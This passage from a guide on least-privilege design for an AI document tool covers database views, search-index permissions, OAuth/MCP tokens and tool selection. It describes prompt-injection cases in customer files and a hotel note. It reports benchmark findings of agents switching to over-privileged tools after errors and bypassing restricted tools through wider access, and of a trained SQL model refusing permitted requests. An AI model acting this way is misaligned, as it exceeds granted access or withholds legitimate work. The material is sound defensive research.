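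Hiding the forbidden tables and columns from the model had mixed results. On BIRD, the violation rate fell from 49.9% to 40.1% for the coding version of DeepSeek V3.2 but rose from 12.7% to 26.8% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini guessed the real names of hidden columns about twice as often as before, and it more often answered from the columns it could see when it should have refused. A database view would stop the guesses from returning any data, but it would not stop the model from using a visible column in place of a hidden one. For example, a proposal might state a coating's salt resistance when the customer had asked about its acid resistance.

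Training cut one SQL model's violations on familiar questions from about 50% to 6%, but the model then refused permitted requests in 20% of cases. Fei and colleagues conclude that the database should still enforce the rules. Enforcement alone doesn't produce a useful answer, as they note, so a user whose query is rejected still has no document.

A second model can check the first one's SQL. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, using Spider and BIRD with four levels of access per database. When GPT-4o-mini decided whether to allow a request and wrote the query in one step, it refused 71% of forbidden requests on Spider and 76% on BIRD. A separate checking step raised this to 86% and 95%, but more than a fifth of the refusals on BIRD were then mistaken. Longer, more complex policies also made every system less reliable. The check could help warn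 users early, but it shouldn't be the only barrier.

Permitted queries can reveal too much when combined. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) warns that ordinary access control may miss leaks that build up over several queries. Suppose a reporting tool is allowed to retrieve average raw-material costs but not the cost of any one product. If ten products average €4.20 a litre, their costs total €42. If nine of them average €4.00, those nine total €36, so the tenth costs €6. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) describes methods that examine each new query together with all the earlier ones. One method looks for the names of sensitive fields, which would catch this example but also block every harmless average. If the queries are fixed, the company can prevent this kind of subtraction by choosing groups of products that don't overlap.

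A tool that has to answer unpredictable questions may still need model-written SQL. It should have its own read-only account with access only to suitable views. If the rows a user may see depend on who is asking, a session setting is too weak a restriction for free-form SQL. Switching to a separate database role for each user isn't enough either, because a query can include a command that switches back to the shared account, as *Proposal*, a message to PostgreSQL's developers, explains. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes views for untrusted queries with a condition such as `salesperson = $@salesperson`. The application supplies the value separately from the query, and it stays fixed while the query runs.

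### Replicas and systems without field permissions

Companies often run reporting queries on a replica, a second copy of the database, so that slow queries don't delay other work. The replica contains the same formulas, so it needs the same limits. It may also be writable. One type of PostgreSQL replica copies chosen tables into an ordinary database, which accepts changes and doesn't inherit the original's views or row rules. If a tool overwrote a drying time there, proposals would contain the wrong figure even though the core database was still correct.

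Some business systems can't restrict access to individual fields, so an account that can open a product record can read all 120 fields. In that case, the company can use the nightly extract, or have ordinary code fetch the record and pass only the 14 fields to the AI tool. That code still holds a credential with access to everything, so the AI tool must not be able to use the credential directly.

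### Search indexes as copies

The coatings tool also searches the shared drive. Tools usually do this through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's context. An indexing program cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a salesperson asks about salt resistance, the software converts the question into a vector too and fetches the passages with the closest vectors.

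The index is in effect a second copy of the documents. Even the vectors alone give little protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research showing that they can be turned back into most of the original text. The paper also describes the search as one "that does not know who is asking." The indexing program needs access to every file it copies. If it doesn't also record who may open each file, anyone who can search the index can read passages from all of them, whatever permissions the company has set on its folders. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in these systems, therefore suggests both removing sensitive information before indexing and restricting access by role.

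Some software fetches the best matches first and then removes the ones the user is not allowed to see. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a finding that this exposes unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. By the time the filter runs, the unauthorized passages have left the index and may be in the application's logs.

Filtering afterwards also gives poor results. Suppose the index holds one report on each of the 40,000 formulations, and a salesperson may read the 2,500 on released products. If relevance is unrelated to permission, the ten best matches will include only 0.6 permitted reports on average (10 × 2,500 ÷ 40,000), and about half of searches will return nothing.

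*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) describes the trade-off between one shared index and separate indexes for each role. A shared index saves space, but most of the search goes through vectors the user can't read, and it may miss good matches. Separate indexes avoid this but store a passage five times if five roles may read it. The coatings company can build a small separate index for proposals, containing only documents it has approved for customers.

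Alternatively, a company can keep the vectors in PostgreSQL and use row-level security. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated 1,000 queries and found leaks in 0.2% when application code filtered results from a separate vector store, but none when PostgreSQL filtered the rows. The simulation deliberately included typical filter bugs, so the 0.2% depends on its assumptions. But at 600 searches a day, that rate would mean about one leak a day.

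Permissions in an index can also become outdated. If a chemist stops sharing a folder at 10 a.m. and the index updates at midnight, the tool can keep quoting the folder for 14 hours. The same thing happens when an employee changes teams. The company can update the index as soon as permissions change. The tool can also check the few passages it has selected against the shared drive's current permissions before adding them to the context.

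*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a document may contain an attacker's instructions even if the user is allowed to read it. The coatings company should therefore keep customers' specifications out of the index. Otherwise, hostile text in one customer's file could enter the context for another customer's proposal months later.

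## Issuing credentials that carry only the needed access

The coatings company's database account can now look up only one released product at a time. But the document tool still uses the credentials from the pilot, including a sales manager's token and a programmer's token. Before replacing them, the company has to decide whose authority the tool should use.

### Service accounts, users and delegation

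| Credential | Who appears to make the request | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | The tool | Every salesperson gets the tool's access |
| User's own authority | The user | The tool gets everything the user can open |
| Delegated token | The user and the tool | A service checks one name and ignores the other |

A service account can turn the tool into a confused deputy. AWS lists not passing on the user's identity as a common mistake, because every call then runs with the agent's permissions. A service account is still the right choice when no user is involved, as with the nightly extract. Microsoft advises giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. If several agents share a secret, nobody can tell which one made a request, and it is hard to revoke access for just one.

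A tool that uses the user's own authority can open every record the user can. This looks safer for a salesperson than for a chemist who can open all 40,000 formulation records. If the chemist asks for a datasheet, hostile text in a customer's file could make the tool read formulas the chemist never asked for, and the access log would show the chemist reading them.

A delegated token names both parties, and the service should allow a request only if both of them may make it. Suppose the company has 5,000 customers, and a salesperson called J. Moreno looks after 60 of them and can see 40 fields on each:

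| | Calculation | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Moreno may see | 60 × 40 | 2,400 |
| The tool may read | 5,000 × 5 | 25,000 |
| The overlap | 60 × 5 | 300 |

It is safest to allow only the access that the tool and its user both have. This prevents the tool from reading Moreno's notes on a customer and Moreno from using the tool to look up a colleague's customers. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* describes a similar arrangement, in which the user's permissions further limit a request even if the tool's role has access to the target.

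Every service along the route has to check both names. If the customer records system reads the user's name and ignores the tool's, a request the tool makes for the chemist gets the chemist's full access again. Microsoft therefore recommends that each downstream service check roles and scope on every call instead of relying on the software that passed the request along.

### One request through OAuth

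Moreno wants the address of the customer with the bridge. The document tool gets customer data through an MCP server, a program that offers it tools, and that server calls the customer API. A separate authorization server, often the system where employees sign in, issues the tokens. The first four steps below follow the flow in the Model Context Protocol's authorization specification:

1. The tool calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply gives the scope that the call needs, such as `customers:read_contact`. It also tells the tool how to find the authorization server.
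2. The tool opens a browser page where Moreno signs in and consents. The tool's request includes the scope and the address of the MCP server.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back with a one-time code, which the tool trades for an access token. The tool must also produce a secret whose fingerprint it sent in step 2, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it.
4. The tool repeats its call with the token. The MCP server checks the token's validity, expiry, scope and audience, which is the service that the token is for.
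5. The MCP server asks the authorization server to exchange this token for a second one, whose audience is the customer API.
6. The customer API checks the second token, gives Moreno's name to the database for its row-level security and returns the contact.

Consent means little in a company, because the customer data isn't Moreno's to give away and Moreno probably can't judge whether the tool needs it. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the Model Context Protocol that the protocol's blog describes as stable, lets an organization grant access centrally through its sign-in system, so employees don't have to approve each connection. The administrator has to choose the scopes carefully, because no one else may ever end up reviewing them.

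#### Token exchange

RFC 8693, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards, describes the exchange in step 5. The MCP server submits Moreno's token along with proof of its own identity. The second token might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "j.moreno",
  "act": { "sub": "proposal-tool" },
  "aud": "https://customers.coatings.example",
  "scope": "customers:read_contact",
  "exp": 1796634900
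}
```

`sub` is the person whose authority the token carries, and `act` is the program acting for that person, here the document tool's MCP server. `aud` is the audience. `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 9:15 a.m. UTC on 7 December 2026.

The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the user. The company should avoid this because the customer API could not then apply the tool's limits. The standard does not guarantee that the new token permits less than the first, so someone has to write authorization server rules that restrict it.

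#### Detailed authorization

The scope in this token still covers all 60 of Moreno's customers. RFC 9396 lets a program ask for something more specific:

```json
{
  "type": "customer_record",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "datatypes": ["company_name", "contact_name", "address"],
  "identifier": "1187"
}
```

The resulting token permits reading three fields for customer 1187. The company has to define the `customer_record` type, and both the authorization server and the customer API must support it.

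*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) objects that every call then needs its own grant, so the user has to confirm every step. This is a problem for a general assistant, but in the proposal portal Moreno has already picked the customer from a menu, so ordinary code can request the detailed token without asking again.

#### Expiry and refresh

AWS recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. A short expiry limits how long a stolen token stays useful, but it can't make up for a broad scope. Copying the whole formulation table takes 80 calls, so a thief making one call per second would finish in 80 seconds.

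A thief who also gets the refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens. The Salesloft Drift thefts went on for at least ten days, far longer than a 15-minute token would last.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for "public clients", which are programs that can't store a secret securely, such as an app on a laptop. Each use of a refresh token produces a new one and cancels the old. If a thief and the real tool both use the same token, the second attempt fails, which can alert the company.

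The coatings tool may not need refresh tokens, because a salesperson is present whenever it drafts a proposal. The browser can fetch a new access token while the salesperson stays signed in.

### Bearer tokens and tokens bound to their holder

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. RFC 9449 defines an alternative, DPoP, that ties a token to a cryptographic key. The tool creates a public key and a matching private key, and keeps the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.

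For each request, the tool uses its private key to sign a proof containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The API checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the one in the token. A thief who copies only the token can't sign a new proof, and an old proof won't work for a different request.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested an implementation with eight cases. One was a valid request. The others were a request for a forbidden action, a stolen token without its key, a token with the wrong key, a reused proof, and proofs with the wrong request type, address or token fingerprint. All eight gave the intended result, but the tests covered only cases the program's designers had thought of, and other implementations could still contain mistakes.

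DPoP would have little effect on prompt injection. If hostile text leads the model to request the wrong record, the tool still signs that request with the correct key. The forbidden action in the test failed because the token also listed the permitted actions and resources. DPoP also fails if a vendor stores its customers' tokens and private keys together and a thief copies both, so buyers have reason to ask where the keys are stored.

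In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, intended to help organizations avoid exposing them to attackers.

### Long-lived keys in storage

Many services still use API keys, which are bearer credentials that often have no expiry date. The coatings company's fourth credential, the key to its model vendor's API, is probably one of these. The coding-agent maker OpenCode had a breach of its Console service in October 2026. *OpenCode Breach Puts OpenAI, Anthropic API Keys at Risk* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4% of users and may have exposed their keys to AI services.

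Deleting a key from the breached service removes only one copy. The AI provider will keep accepting any other copy until somebody revokes the key with the provider. The inventory should therefore record who issued each credential as well as who stores it.

A tool can also come across credentials that nobody meant to give it. If a programmer saved an administrator's token in a text file on the shared drive, a document tool that searches the drive may put the token in the model's context. A model that can run commands or send web requests could then use it, perhaps while trying to get around an error. Limiting the tool's official credentials wouldn't prevent this.

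Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that "a credential that does not exist in an agent's context cannot be misused". The coatings company should search its shared drive for keys and tokens, revoke any it finds, and keep the tool's own credentials in software the model can't read.

### The Model Context Protocol's current rules

The newest version of the protocol is dated 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls it the fifth release and says it strengthens authorization. But authorization is still optional, so a product can support the protocol without requiring a token. The authorization rules cover only servers that a tool reaches over HTTP. A server that runs on the same computer and communicates with the tool directly should take its credentials from its local environment instead.

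The most important rule for a document tool is the ban on token passthrough. An MCP server must accept only tokens whose audience is that server, and it must not forward a client's token to another service. The specification requires a separate token for the other service, so the coatings company's MCP server needs a second token in step 5. Token exchange is one way to get it.

The reason for the ban on forwarding tokens is clearer when an outside company runs one of the servers. Suppose marketing connects a vendor's MCP server, and Moreno's tool sends it a token. If the customer API accepted tokens meant for other services, the vendor, or anyone who broke into its systems, could use that token to read Moreno's customer records. A dishonest server can ignore the rule, so the ban works only if services also check each token's audience, the service it was issued for.

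The July version also covers tools that use several authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, somebody who controls one of these servers gets the tool to send it a code or token from another. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the protocol, says a tool must check the issuer's identity whenever an authorization response includes it. Authorization servers don't yet have to include it, but according to the specification, a later version is expected to require it. Model Context Protocol (2026) also requires a tool to register again if the authorization server changes, and forbids it from reusing its old credentials with the new one.

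Two rules about scopes could widen access if nobody is careful:

- If the server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the tool requests every scope on the server's published list. The specification intends this list to be a minimal set, but a programmer could easily read its name, `scopes_supported`, as an invitation to list everything.
- If a later call needs more access, the tool should request the new scope together with the ones it requested before. This avoids losing permissions that it still needs, but the grant can grow throughout a session.

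The coatings company's authorization server should refuse any scope outside the data specification, no matter how the tool requests it. AWS warns against expanding permissions after access errors without checking whether the request was legitimate. AWS also suggests generating a minimal policy from activity logs, but this would work badly for the pilot because its API returned whole formulation records, and a policy based on past use would probably permit whole records too.

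### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not finished any guidance specifically on AI agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST (2026) asked the public what problems agents pose that other software doesn't, which standards people already use, and how to authorize and audit agents and limit prompt injection. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

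The project is still taking comments. The NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, has published a summary of the comments and plans to release further material gradually. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the original proposal used "AI". Two blog posts accompany the project. Fisher (2026) argued in August, in *Back to the Future*, that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

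A company can't wait for NIST to finish its work on agent identity before replacing a key with no expiry date. It should also question any vendor that claims to comply with a NIST standard for agent identity.

### Where scopes fall short

A scope usually names an operation, such as reading files, and often applies to a whole application. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send Bob $100. An ordinary OAuth scope can allow the agent to make transfers, but it doesn't specify the amount or the recipient. They argue that adding more scopes wouldn't solve this, because there are too many possible combinations and some values depend on earlier results.

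There are about 2.6 billion ways to choose 3 products for a proposal from the coatings company's 2,500, so the company can't define a scope for each combination. It can define one scope for "14 fields on released products" and put the three product codes in a detailed request.

Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege into five levels: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which records or recipients the call names, how much data it returns, and how much authority a second agent receives. A typical scope deals mainly with the first. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and similarly found that they control which tools an agent has but don't check by default whether it may make a particular call.

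### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tries to find the narrowest set of existing scopes that covers a task. This is hard because several scopes may permit the same call. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the API's 37 operations (methods) are available through more than one route in the scope hierarchy.

MiniScope reads a service's documentation to find out which methods each scope permits. The agent submits a plan of its calls, and a solver looks for the cheapest combination of scopes that covers them all. The cost of a scope is normally the number of methods it permits. Suppose a proposal needs `get_product` and `get_customer`, and the coatings company offers three scopes:

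| Scope | Methods it permits | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| `products:read` | 2 | `get_product` |
| `customers:read` | 2 | `get_customer` |
| `sales:all` | 12 | Both |

The first two scopes have a combined weight of 4 and the third has a weight of 12, so the solver chooses the first two. The user then either refuses any new permission or approves it once, for the session or permanently. The agent receives only a session token. MiniScope keeps the real credentials, checks each call and adds the credential to it only if the user has granted the necessary permission.

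Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with model-written requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. MiniScope added 1–6% to task time. When they had language models choose the scopes instead, leading commercial models found the minimal set 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. Newer models would probably do better, but a solver uses less compute and gives the same answer each time.

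They also examined the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude used for outside services, and found six with more access than their tools needed:

| Connector | Methods permitted | Methods under minimal scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

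The ChatGPT connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar advertised read-only features, but their permissions allowed changes and deletions. Claude's extra permission for Google Drive was optional. These results are from 2025, and the vendors may have changed the connectors since. A buyer can still compare the permissions on the consent screen with the tool's advertised features.

MiniScope can't be more precise than the scopes it chooses from. Once a user grants `products:read`, hostile text could lead the agent to look up every product, and MiniScope would allow it. The default cost also treats all methods alike, although permission to delete every file is worse than permission to read ten settings. Developers can choose a different cost. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is always a single best answer. If two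 sets of scopes have the same cost, one might expose customer records and the other prices, and the solver would choose between them arbitrarily.

The approach also depends on users making sensible decisions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope prompted the user to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At that rate, 200 proposals a day would produce 36 to 120 prompts. The coatings company can avoid these prompts because its salespeople all need the same scopes.

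### PAuth

Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, doesn't use scopes. The user signs the text of a task, and each service works out which calls the task should produce. In their main example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000:

1. Chase's server has a language model translate the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model sees the task and the list of available tools, but no outside text.
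2. Ordinary software extracts a rule from the program: Chase should expect a transfer to Citi for the balance divided by four, and only if the balance is over $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that records the value and where it came from.
4. The agent requests a transfer of $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and accepts the transfer.

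If the agent requests $301 or a different recipient, Chase asks the user for approval. The agent can't invent a balance because it can't forge Citi's signature. At the coatings company, a task naming MX-410, MX-420 and MX-430 would let the tool look up those three products, but looking up an unreleased one would require approval.

The tests used 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls pending the user's approval, so a user who approves everything would still let a bad call through. It allowed all 100 tasks without interruption after Sharma and colleagues had rewritten the vague ones. With the original wording, it allowed only 71, and the other 29 needed the user's approval because they left out details or referred to a file.

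These results are impressive, but the tasks were mostly clear and complete, and the 634 calls came from the designers rather than from attackers adapting to the system. PAuth also depends on users carefully reviewing every task. When a task refers to an email address in a file, the agent can copy the address into the text and highlight it for the user to confirm. An attacker who changed the file could then succeed if the user missed just one wrong address. Surapani and colleagues similarly warn that someone could manipulate a prompt to request a broader task than the user intended.

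Every service also has to run a language model and read the task. For the tested models, this cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task, so 200 proposals a day would cost at most $7.60 per service. Privacy may matter more than cost, because if a salesperson mentions a confidential bid in the request, every service involved can read about it.

### Credentials for the coatings company

The coatings company can get most of PAuth's precision without a model interpreting the task. Moreno's menu choices already identify the customer and the three products, so the portal's code can put those choices directly into a token request. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* tested a similar arrangement, in which people reviewed the permitted actions and resources for each task beforehand and the model couldn't add to them.

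| Connection | Pilot credential | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation table | Service account's key with no expiry | A one-hour credential for an account that can only run the product lookup |
| Customer records | Sales manager's token | A 15-minute token that names the salesperson, the tool and one customer |
| Shared drive | Programmer's token | A token for the tool's own account, which can open only the proposals folder |
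| Hosted AI model | Key to the vendor's API | A separate key for this tool, with a named owner and a replacement date |

The product lookup can use a service account because every salesperson may see the same 14 fields. A token limited to the three products would expose only 42 values if stolen, instead of 35,000. But the company already gives those values to customers, so it should replace the customer and shared-drive tokens first.

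## Choosing which tools the model can call

The new credentials limit what the document tool can reach, but within those limits the model still chooses what to do. The portal avoids this problem because its models have no tools, but some documents don't fit a form. When a customer asks about repainting over rust, a salesperson might want the document tool to draft a technical reply, and nobody knows beforehand which products the reply will mention. The model needs some tools for this work, and the company has to choose them.

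### Cutting the list

Suppose the model had six tools in the pilot:

| Pilot tool | What it can do | Change |
|---|---|---|
| `run_query` | Run any SQL the model writes | Replace with `get_released_product_datasheet` |
| `get_formulation` | Return all 120 fields of any record | Remove, since the datasheet tool covers the need |
| `find_customer` | Return any customer by number | Replace with `get_current_customer` |
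| `manage_files` | Read, change and delete files | Split into `read_approved_text` and `save_draft` |
| `send_email` | Send anything to any address | Remove, since the salesperson can send the reply |
| `fetch_web_page` | Open any web address | Remove, since no document has needed it |

Four narrow tools remain. `get_released_product_datasheet` takes a product code and returns 14 fields, so a reviewer can see what it exposes before approving it, whereas approving `run_query` means approving every query the model might write. The restricted database account would now reject most of those queries, but `run_query` would become dangerous again if somebody later gave the account more access.

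If one tool both reads and deletes files, the company has to allow both actions or neither. Separate tools, such as `read_approved_text` and `save_draft`, can each have their own credential, and the software can offer `save_draft` only when there is a draft to save.

Logs show which tools the model never calls, but the model may also call tools it doesn't need. *PRISM*, a 2026 paper, describes a way to find these by hiding some of the tools, rerunning the tasks in a sandbox and checking which tasks fail. The coatings company could do this with 50 old requests. Hiding each of the six pilot tools in turn would take 300 runs, and the company can then remove any tool whose absence makes no difference.

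### Taking the choice of record away from the model

The `get_current_customer` tool has no parameters. The salesperson picks the customer from a menu, and ordinary code supplies the customer number, so the model can't select a different customer.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on a hotel booking system. The user was entitled to see three hotels' data but was working on one. In one version, the model filled in a hotel number and the server checked that the user was entitled to see that hotel's data. In another, the tool had no hotel parameter. In some trials, the user made a plausible request for another hotel's figures, saying they were preparing a comparison.

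With the parameter, the models tried to fetch the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server returned it every time. Without the parameter, the tool never returned another hotel's data in 56 trials. In 12 of those 56, however, the agent bypassed the tool and got the data using its wider access to the computer, which a document tool does not need.

This user was allowed to see all three hotels' data, but the same call also works when the request comes from an attacker. A Gemini model fetched another hotel's data in 9 of 18 trials where a guest's note contained hidden instructions.

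A third version kept the parameter and told the model never to fetch another hotel's data. This also prevented every leak in 33 trials of the plausible request, but only because the models followed the instruction. Without it, Claude Opus 5 fetched the data in all 18 of its trials, while three versions of GPT-5.6 declined in all 15 of theirs. A company that relies on the model's judgement would have to recheck it at every update.

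J. Moreno looks after 60 customers, so if the contact tool had a customer parameter, hostile text in one customer's specification could make the model retrieve the contacts of the other 59. The datasheet tool can keep its product code parameter, because a reply may need values for any released product and the company gives customers those values anyway.

### Hiding a tool doesn't block it

If the company removes `run_query` from the list shown to the model but leaves it running on the server, calls to it may still work. A model might guess the name or find it in an old document, and an attacker with the tool's credential doesn't need the list to call it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, make their whole defence conditional on the server refusing calls to any tool not on the current list.

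*Taming AI Agents with seL4*, another 2026 paper, enforces the tool list in a layer below the model. It puts the agent in an isolated compartment with a separate channel to each function the task needs, so the agent cannot reach any others. The coatings company can use a simpler method, which is to delete the old tools from the server and then call each one by name to confirm that the server rejects the call. The remaining tools still need checks on their arguments and responses.

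### How models choose between narrow and powerful tools

Including a few powerful tools in the list would matter less if the model used them only when necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do this. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, was published in June and has 544 scenarios. Each gives the model a task and six tools, three with low privileges and three with higher privileges. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so the model never needs a powerful one.

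In one scenario, the model has to change an employee's manager. The three narrow tools go through the normal HR process. The powerful ones include a direct change to the employee database that skips all validation. The narrow tools return temporary errors, such as a message that the service is down for maintenance. The model then has up to five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. The benchmark counts a failure if the model uses a powerful tool before trying every narrow one.

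Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. The scenarios about databases and those in which the powerful tool exposes more data than the task needs are especially relevant to a document tool.

| Model | Failures, database tasks | Failures, excess data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5 | 6.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.0% | 17.2% |
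| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.9% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 26.5% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.3% | 24.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 42.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.3% | 54.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.2 failed in 53 scenarios by choosing a powerful tool, and in 48 of them it did so only after a temporary error that had nothing to do with privileges. It chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

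The same thing could happen at the coatings company if the datasheet tool timed out while `run_query` was still available. Removing `run_query` prevents this. Ordinary code can also retry a failed lookup two or three times before returning an error to the model.

### Training and instructions

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, a method for this kind of training, to two small models. Both became much better at refusing harmful tasks. On ToolPrivBench, one model's failure rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, but the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is not very surprising, since a request to change an employee's manager is harmless.

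Telling models to prefer the least powerful tool reduced failures, but the effect weakened once the narrow tools started returning errors. Training aimed at this behaviour reduced failures more, cutting Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little change in its general abilities. The training and test scenarios were separate but had the same design, so the improvement might be smaller on real tools.

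Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 of their own tasks, rewarding it for using no more authority than necessary. Unnecessary use of authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8% on their own tests, but the failure rate on ToolPrivBench barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. Training on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, lowered that rate to 38.1%, or to 26.7% with an added instruction. Tu and Tu conclude that such training doesn't replace permission checks.

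Models released since Yang and colleagues ran their tests may choose tools better, but there is some evidence that the problem outlasted the models in the table. Tu and Tu describe a separate benchmark, FORTIS, that showed substantial use of excess privileges among ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The most recent rerun of ToolPrivBench, from October 2026, doesn't include a newer generation of models, but it tests a simple remedy.

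### Showing the model each tool's privileges

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran all 544 scenarios on eight models. They added a label to each tool's description giving its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The models could ignore the label. As a control, they also tested labels in the same format that gave the tool's typical response time instead.

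The results for Qwen3.5-397B show the general pattern:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response-time labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to prefer low privileges | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

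The benchmark has its own measure of when a model uses a powerful tool "too early". Privilege labels halved these early uses, but the model still used a powerful tool at some point almost as often as it did without labels. In one scenario without labels, the model tried one narrow tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three narrow tools, got an error from each and then used the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first narrow tool, which worked.

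The benchmark's measure therefore misses many unnecessary uses of powerful tools. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18.0% of scenarios but at some point in 87.3%, although a second call to any narrow tool would have succeeded. Errors were again the main cause in two of the three models tested with and without errors. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 70.4% of scenarios with errors and 8.1% without them, while errors made no difference for Llama-3.1-8B.

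Labels affect which tools a model chooses, but with most models they mainly delay the use of a powerful tool. Combining labels with the instruction usually worked best, though GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished more scenarios without a powerful tool when they had only the instruction. Labels are easy to add, but they don't justify keeping a tool that the company could remove.

The company should also write the labels itself. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, the labels kept most of their effect on the two models tested. This helps if somebody makes a mistake, but it also suggests that a model may follow a false label from a careless or dishonest outside server.

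### Elastic least privilege

A fixed list of tools is awkward for an assistant whose tasks vary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant with a GitHub token that makes about 40 tools available, 16 of which can write. Summarizing one project's open issues takes two read-only tools, but the next task might be to fix some code, which requires writing.

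One proposal gives the agent a small permanent set of permissions and lets it borrow more for a limited time. Borrowing uses up a budget that slowly refills, and the agent sees how much each option would use before choosing. In the proposal's example, permission to read has a weight of 1, to write 3 and to administer 9. The amount used per minute is the total weight of the borrowed permissions times a multiplier, which rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. Repeated requests also raise this rate.

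One such combination is untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. The multiplier is 1.5 when a session has one of these and 3 when it has two, and the software always refuses the third. A coatings session that has read a customer's specification already has untrusted text. Borrowing permission to read a sensitive record would then use 1 × 3 = 3 units a minute, and the software would refuse to let the model email the result. It would still refuse after the model gives the permission back, because the sensitive data is still in the model's context.

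The refusal protects a formula much better than the budget does. In the paper's simulated attack, hostile text makes the agent request one private code repository after another. The budget runs out after eight, and by then the agent could have read them all. Only the rule against the third element stops the agent from publishing them.

The simulation uses made-up settings to illustrate the idea, and nobody has yet shown that the whole system works. The label experiment tested only whether visible costs change a model's choices, without a budget or any other enforcement. A coatings company with four tools can do without the budget, but the rule against the forbidden combination is useful when somebody asks to add a fifth.

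### Narrowing the list at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes software that changes the list of tools the model can call while the agent works. Before deployment, the software reads the agent's code and runs the agent to find out which tools exist and what they do. It then rewrites the tools' descriptions to match what they do and labels each tool as low or high risk. During a task, the model keeps all the low-risk tools. If the model proposes only high-risk calls, the software narrows the list to the tools in that proposal, and a second model checks each call against the task's progress.

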